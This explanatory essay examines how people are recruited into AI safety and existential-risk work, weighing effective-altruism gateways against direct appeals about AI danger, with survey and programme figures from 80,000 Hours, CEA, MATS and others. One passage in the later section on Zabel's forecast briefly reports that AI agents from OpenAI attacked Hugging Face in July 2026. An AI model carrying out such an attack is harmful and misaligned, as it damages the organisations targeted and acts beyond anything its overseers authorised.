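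In Rethink Priorities' follow-up survey, 304 people gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the effective altruism community, and 16% of them said too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason. Similar shares named scandals (18%) and the movement's leadership (20%). These percentages cover only people explaining their dissatisfaction, so a smaller share of the whole movement may hold these views. They also don't show how many donors or volunteers the other causes lost.

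Another participant in the 2022 exchange explained how the losses could outweigh the gains. People already concerned about extinction might find the work anyway, while others might never join if extinction dominated the introduction. Suppose a talk centred on poverty attracts 50 people who will work on poverty or animals and 10 who will work on existential risk, while a talk that leads with extinction attracts 30 and 12. Leading with extinction gains two people for existential risk and loses 20 for the movement's other causes. A longtermist might accept that trade, but someone who runs a malaria charity would not.

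This makes it hard for one introduction to satisfy everyone. Leading with existential risk is more candid but drives away people who came to help the poor, while playing it down makes newcomers more likely to feel deceived later. Separate gateways ease the conflict, because a poverty group can talk sincerely about poverty and people worried about extinction can join another group.

### If the direct appeal were the only way in

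A direct gateway would have its own drawbacks, one of which is that it may depend on a forecast. Suppose recruiters warn that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, and they are right about the odds. There is still a 90% chance that it won't happen, and many people will then call the warning a false alarm. In 2022, MacAskill worried that if AI progress slowed and the danger no longer seemed close, the people who had spread the warning would get a bad reputation. Progress has not slowed since then, so his prediction remains untested.

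Recruiters can reduce this problem by explaining that a 10% chance of disaster means a 90% chance of no disaster, and by avoiding dates they can't defend. But a participant in the same exchange pointed out that people have learned, mostly rightly, to ignore prophets of doom. Headlines can easily leave out the probability, and recruiters don't control how other people repeat their message.

A direct appeal would also put some people off because of its label. MacAskill had noticed that many people hated the idea of AI risk and associated it with the technology industry or with doomsday cults.

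A direct gateway could also send too many people into one field. MacAskill thought most people working on existential risk believed the large majority of it came from AI, so a message about extinction would in practice be a message about AI. That might leave biosecurity and nuclear security short of people even if the total number of recruits rose, since a virologist or an arms-control lawyer is unlikely to answer an appeal for machine-learning researchers. Separate appeals for each field would help if someone paid for them. Recruiting through effective altruism does not guarantee balance either, since AI safety jobs have increasingly dominated 80,000 Hours' job board.

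The most serious problem would be recruiting people who make the danger worse. To persuade engineers that AI could kill everyone, a recruiter has to persuade them that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and some may then want to build it. MacAskill raised this worry in his reply to Alexander and said that such enthusiasm was already common in Silicon Valley.

The altruism-first route has also led people to work at companies that build advanced AI. Karnofsky and Nanda both joined Anthropic, and Justen and colleagues list OpenAI and DeepMind among the employers of the experts they invited. In 2020, Open Philanthropy's advisers rated OpenAI employees highly, which suggests that some influential people in the movement saw such jobs as a good use of a career.

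That is not enough to show that career advice from effective altruism has made AI more capable. Some of these people would have joined the companies without advice, and many, like Nanda, work on safety. Job titles can mislead too, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful and easier to sell.

The effect of career advice depends on who would have taken the job otherwise. Suppose advisers help 100 people into AI companies, and 30 of them work on making models more powerful. If equally good candidates would have filled 25 of those 30 posts anyway, the advice has added five people's work to making models more powerful. It has also added whatever the other 70 contribute to safety beyond what their replacements would have done. Those contributions might outweigh the harm, or the five might include someone whose discovery brings dangerous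 systems years closer. The same calculation applies to engineers recruited by direct appeal.

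## How have recruiting organisations changed course?

In June 2023 Zabel publicly urged recruiters to put less emphasis on effective altruism and longtermism. By October her employer, Open Philanthropy, had renamed her team from "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". "Capacity building" means bringing people into a field and training them. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session about jobs there, staff explained that people don't need a longtermist philosophy to work on the risks from AI or engineered disease. They had chosen the new name from a few candidates after a survey.

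That part of the organisation was originally called "global catastrophic risks", and the staff said the new name was not a sharp break from how they already worked. They gave no figures on whether the new name attracted different people.

*Tom Barnes's Quick takes* (Barnes, 2023) grouped it with Zabel's post and a newly named fund at Giving What We Can as signs that organisations were justifying work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons by pointing to the catastrophes themselves rather than to longtermism. Barnes was mildly against this trend. He thought it might bring more resources to those causes, but at the expense of other longtermist projects and of how well the community reasons. For example, a project on how good the far future will be does not obviously fit under a heading about catastrophes.

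The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and the team now works mostly on AI. Its 11 staff make up a third of the funder's AI grantmakers. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal argues that more people should do this kind of work. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety adds almost as much as their own career would, if the friend would not have entered the field anyway. Her evidence is that 60% of the people in the funder's 2023 survey named a programme or organisation her team was funding among their four main influences.

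That figure supports recruiting in general, but it can't show which route works better, because the team's largest grantees include MATS and BlueDot Impact as well as the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours.

In comments on LessWrong, Bergal also answered two doubts about recruiting when powerful AI may be close. She wrote that people, even some university students, often do useful work within a year of first getting involved, so she would hesitate mainly over programmes for high-school students. She also expected recruiting to speed up AI development much less than it might have in the past, because so much other money and interest now goes into AI. Both are her impressions as a grantmaker, though she has watched many recruits.

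### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, explained that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most staff would have predicted five years earlier. Bowerman added that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them.

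The organisation kept its ranking of causes, which AI had topped since 2016, but would offer less to people interested in other problems. It would publish almost nothing new on topics unrelated to AI, do little or no research into other careers, and list fewer jobs outside AI. In *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*, the head of its advising team added that applicants who were not mainly interested in AI would face a higher bar, though advisers would still talk to some of them.

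One commenter, Rockwell, wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under a separate name and keep the old organisation, which had spent 13 years building trust and a large audience. Rockwell thought the old organisation could "meet people where they were" and help them find a useful career even if they did not share its view of AI. Another commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full time and mostly accepted longtermism, but was also disappointed. zdgroff argued that 80,000 Hours brought people in through a general interest in doing good, and that it was too uncertain which cause was most important for a central organisation to commit entirely to one.

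Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, said the staff had considered a separate website and might still create one. But he said the existing site did not convey how urgent they thought AI was, and they wanted to be honest about that. He acknowledged that a narrower focus might reach the traditional audience less well, which could even reduce the organisation's effect on AI, but said that staying broad might miss people it had never reached. He had no estimate of either group's size, so the organisation had to judge the same unknown yields that Thaya and his critics had argued over.

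80,000 Hours has already revised the forecast behind its decision to focus more on AGI. Until January 2026, the announcement on its own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), referred to "AGI by 2030". It now refers to "within the next decade", with a note that staff consider AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but give neither period more than a 50% probability. The organisation kept the strategy. Its May 2026 strategy (80,000 Hours, 2026) still describes it as cause-neutral and promises to change course if AI stops looking like the most pressing problem, though a delay of a few years only mildly tests that promise.

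Although 80,000 Hours now leads with the danger, the same strategy shows that it still looks for people who think like effective altruists. It aims at able people, typically aged 18 to 45, who are open to thinking impartially about others and about scale. Longtermism remains one of its basic assumptions. Its career guide, which it planned to publish as a book in May 2026, keeps the general advice on doing good and adds two chapters on AI.

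80,000 Hours' results for 2025 are weak evidence of whether its change of focus helped, because we don't know what the old focus would have achieved in the same year, with AI constantly in the news. Its *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 organisations that hire through its job board. The survey found about 181 placements that the staff had not known about. Among the 45 organisations with usable answers, the board supplied roughly a fifth of the top candidates, but it also sent more weak candidates than in 2024. Visits to the website fell, which the staff attributed mainly to spending less on marketing to attract newsletter subscribers. One of its videos about AI passed three million views.

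### The Centre for Effective Altruism stays broad

Eight days after 80,000 Hours' announcement, the Centre for Effective Altruism published a strategy that took the opposite approach. Its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, had set this direction the previous summer in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (2024), where he argued that effective altruism is bigger than any one cause, and that its value comes from asking how best to help others and having good tools for answering.

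In *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) rejected "becoming an AI org". This was a deliberate choice, since the centre's board had been open to other directions when it was looking for a chief executive. They believed that no other set of principles could do as much about the world's most pressing problems as effective altruism's, and that many more people should use them. They also wanted to end what they called a defensive crouch after FTX's collapse. Surveys found that few people knew much about effective altruism, so they thought the public's opinion of it was not yet fixed and that better communication could improve it.

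The centre set itself a target of 7.5–10% growth in 2025 at each level of involvement. It reported 20–25%.

| Level of involvement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring, such as reading several pages of the website | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Returning, such as finishing an online course | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Starting to act on the ideas, such as attending a main conference | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| Recent participants now in recognisably high-impact jobs | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

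The growth reversed two years of moderate decline, while like-for-like spending rose by only 0.4%. It was uneven. Attendance at introductory events tripled from 205 to 638 at a few university groups that receive extra support, while the number of people logging in to the EA Forum rose by 1%. The centre had deliberately stopped pursuing growth in 2024, so part of the recovery probably came from pursuing it again.

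A more serious problem for comparing the routes is that the first three rows count involvement, whether a student came to hear about AI or malaria. The last row is closer to what matters, but it omits donations and less recognisable jobs, and staff had to estimate the end of the year because of an interruption in the data. Asked about career changes, a newly hired evaluator at the Centre for Effective Altruism said that measuring them was a top priority. The figures show that a broad movement could still attract more people in 2025, but not how many of them went on to existential-risk work.

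Giving What We Can has stayed broad as well. Its donors support causes from global health and animal welfare to climate and AI safety, and it hopes eventually to have a million people pledging (*Announcing our 2026 strategy*, 2026). It reported about 1,100 new pledges of a tenth of income in 2025, and growth of 20–30% in new pledges and pledged donations (*GWWC's 2026 strategy*, 2026). An organisation that recruits donors has less reason to narrow its focus than one that recruits researchers, because a person who cares only about malaria can donate immediately.

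### A separate path into AI safety

Someone worried about AI can now go from a first lesson to full-time research training without joining effective altruism. BlueDot Impact offers a two-hour introduction to AI and a course on AGI strategy, which it recommends taking before its technical course. ML4Good (2026) runs bootcamps for about 20 people and asks applicants to have done something first, such as taking a BlueDot course or attending a university group's events. MATS provides full-time research trainees with mentors, housing and a stipend.

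These programmes also seek people whom the older routes miss. In its latest call for applicants, MATS says it is looking for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook", including technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. MATS reports that it has 631 alumni and that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. It selects people who already want such work, which may partly explain the high rate.

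BlueDot works with a much larger group. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and "100s" now work on making AI go well. If "100s" means fewer than 1,000, the share is below 10%, compared with the 14% implied by 80,000 Hours' figures for its alumni. Recent students may not have had time to find a job.

Students have also formed separate groups, and Coefficient Giving has a policy of supporting them. Bergal particularly recommends Kairos, which advises and funds AI safety groups at universities, because she thinks such groups get far too little attention given how many careers university groups have influenced.

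The history of the Harvard AI Safety Team shows how the two routes can overlap. When a student named Gabe arrived at Harvard, someone gave him a copy of Ord's *The Precipice*. There was no formal AI safety team yet, but seven to ten people met every week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He joined them, went to workshops and a research bootcamp, and later became the team's director. Kaufman, who came to the field through the team's reading group, could start with AI because others had already built the team.

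Someone who hears a warning about AI can now join a course the same week, when in 2017 the same warning might have given them nothing to join. If direct recruiting works better today, the new courses and groups may be as much the reason as the message.

### Has Zabel's forecast come true?

Zabel had expected an introduction through effective altruism to look out of touch once powerful AI seemed near, especially after alarming incidents and prominent warnings. By autumn 2026 there had been plenty of both. In July, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and prominent scientists also issued warnings. The softer timeline at 80,000 Hours shows that even people who work on AI risk did not all think AGI was getting closer. But an AGI date between 2030 and 2035 is still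 close by the standards of 2012, the year Zabel used for comparison.

Before the events of 2026, Open Philanthropy removed effective altruism from a team's name and 80,000 Hours moved its effort to AI. Zabel led the renamed team, and many staff at 80,000 Hours had considered AI the top priority for years. These decisions show that experienced recruiters came to share Zabel's view, but they are not evidence about how newcomers respond.

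The growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism counts against a strong version of the forecast. AI was already in the news every day in 2025, yet more people came to introductory events about effective altruism and more finished its courses. But those figures end before the attack on Hugging Face, and they include people interested in animals or poverty, whom Zabel never expected an AI scare to drive away.

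Growth on one route also doesn't rule out faster growth on the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that effective altruism brought 1,000 people a year into existential-risk work and direct appeals brought 200. If those numbers rise to 1,200 and 2,000, effective altruism's share of new recruits falls from 83% to 38% even though it is still growing. Zabel would then be right that recruiters should spend more on direct appeals, despite being wrong that the effective altruism introduction puts people off.

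In autumn 2026, student groups of both kinds are recruiting for the first time since the July attack. A useful study would compare people invited to a general introduction with people on the same campuses invited to one about AI. It would have to follow them beyond the first meeting, since people frightened by the summer's events might attend once and never return.

### What would a surge in applications prove?

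MATS has had three application deadlines in 2026. The summer round, which drew about 2,200 applicants, closed on 18 January and the autumn round closed on 7 June, both before the attack on Hugging Face. The winter round closed on 6 September, so it is the first that could show a response. We don't have a count of its applicants, or a breakdown of how applicants to any of the three rounds first became concerned about AI, so we can't say whether the summer's events brought more people in, or by which route.

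A higher number would be hard to interpret anyway, because MATS changed the offer. MATS's *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026) advertised a stipend of $5,000 a month for the autumn. For the winter, MATS raised the stipend by 28% to $6,400 and doubled the maximum monthly computing budget for its technical projects to $16,000. Earlier in the year, MATS (2026) had shortened its application for the summer round so most people could finish it in an hour or two. A shorter form brings in people who are only mildly interested, so that round's total of 2,200 is hard to compare with those of previous years.

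The field was also becoming a safer career choice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours advertised eight posts with salaries between $90,000 and $253,000. An engineer who applied to MATS in September may have done so because the news was frightening, because the pay was attractive, or because there seemed likely to be a job afterwards.

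In its guide to recruiting for AI safety, 80,000 Hours credits some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in AI that followed large language models, but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without organised recruiting. This is probably right, because people worried by the news still have to learn what the work involves and find someone to pay them to do it. The guide also notes that many people now worry about AI before a recruiter reaches them. If a course enrols such people, a large share of them may go on to work in the field even though the course didn't persuade them of the danger.

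News coverage can make a recruiting route look more successful while its yield falls. In this invented example, the general introduction to effective altruism reaches the same number of people in both years, but ten times as many people read that AI could kill everyone.

| | People reached | Applicants | Share who apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism, before | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Effective altruism, after | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
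| Direct warning, before | 500,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Direct warning, after | 5,000,000 | 2,500 | 0.05% |

Total applications rise from 2,000 to 3,500, and the direct route's share rises from half to 71%, but each person who hears the warning is now only a quarter as likely to apply. A recruiter might still welcome the extra 1,500 applicants, particularly if newspapers reached them for free. The increase would be a poor reason to cancel the introductory talks, though, because they recruit as well as they did before.

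More applicants also don't automatically mean more researchers. If applications to MATS doubled and the number of places stayed the same, the programme would train the same number of people, chosen from a larger group. The extra applicants would add to the workforce only if they were better than the people they replaced, or if someone paid for more mentors and places.
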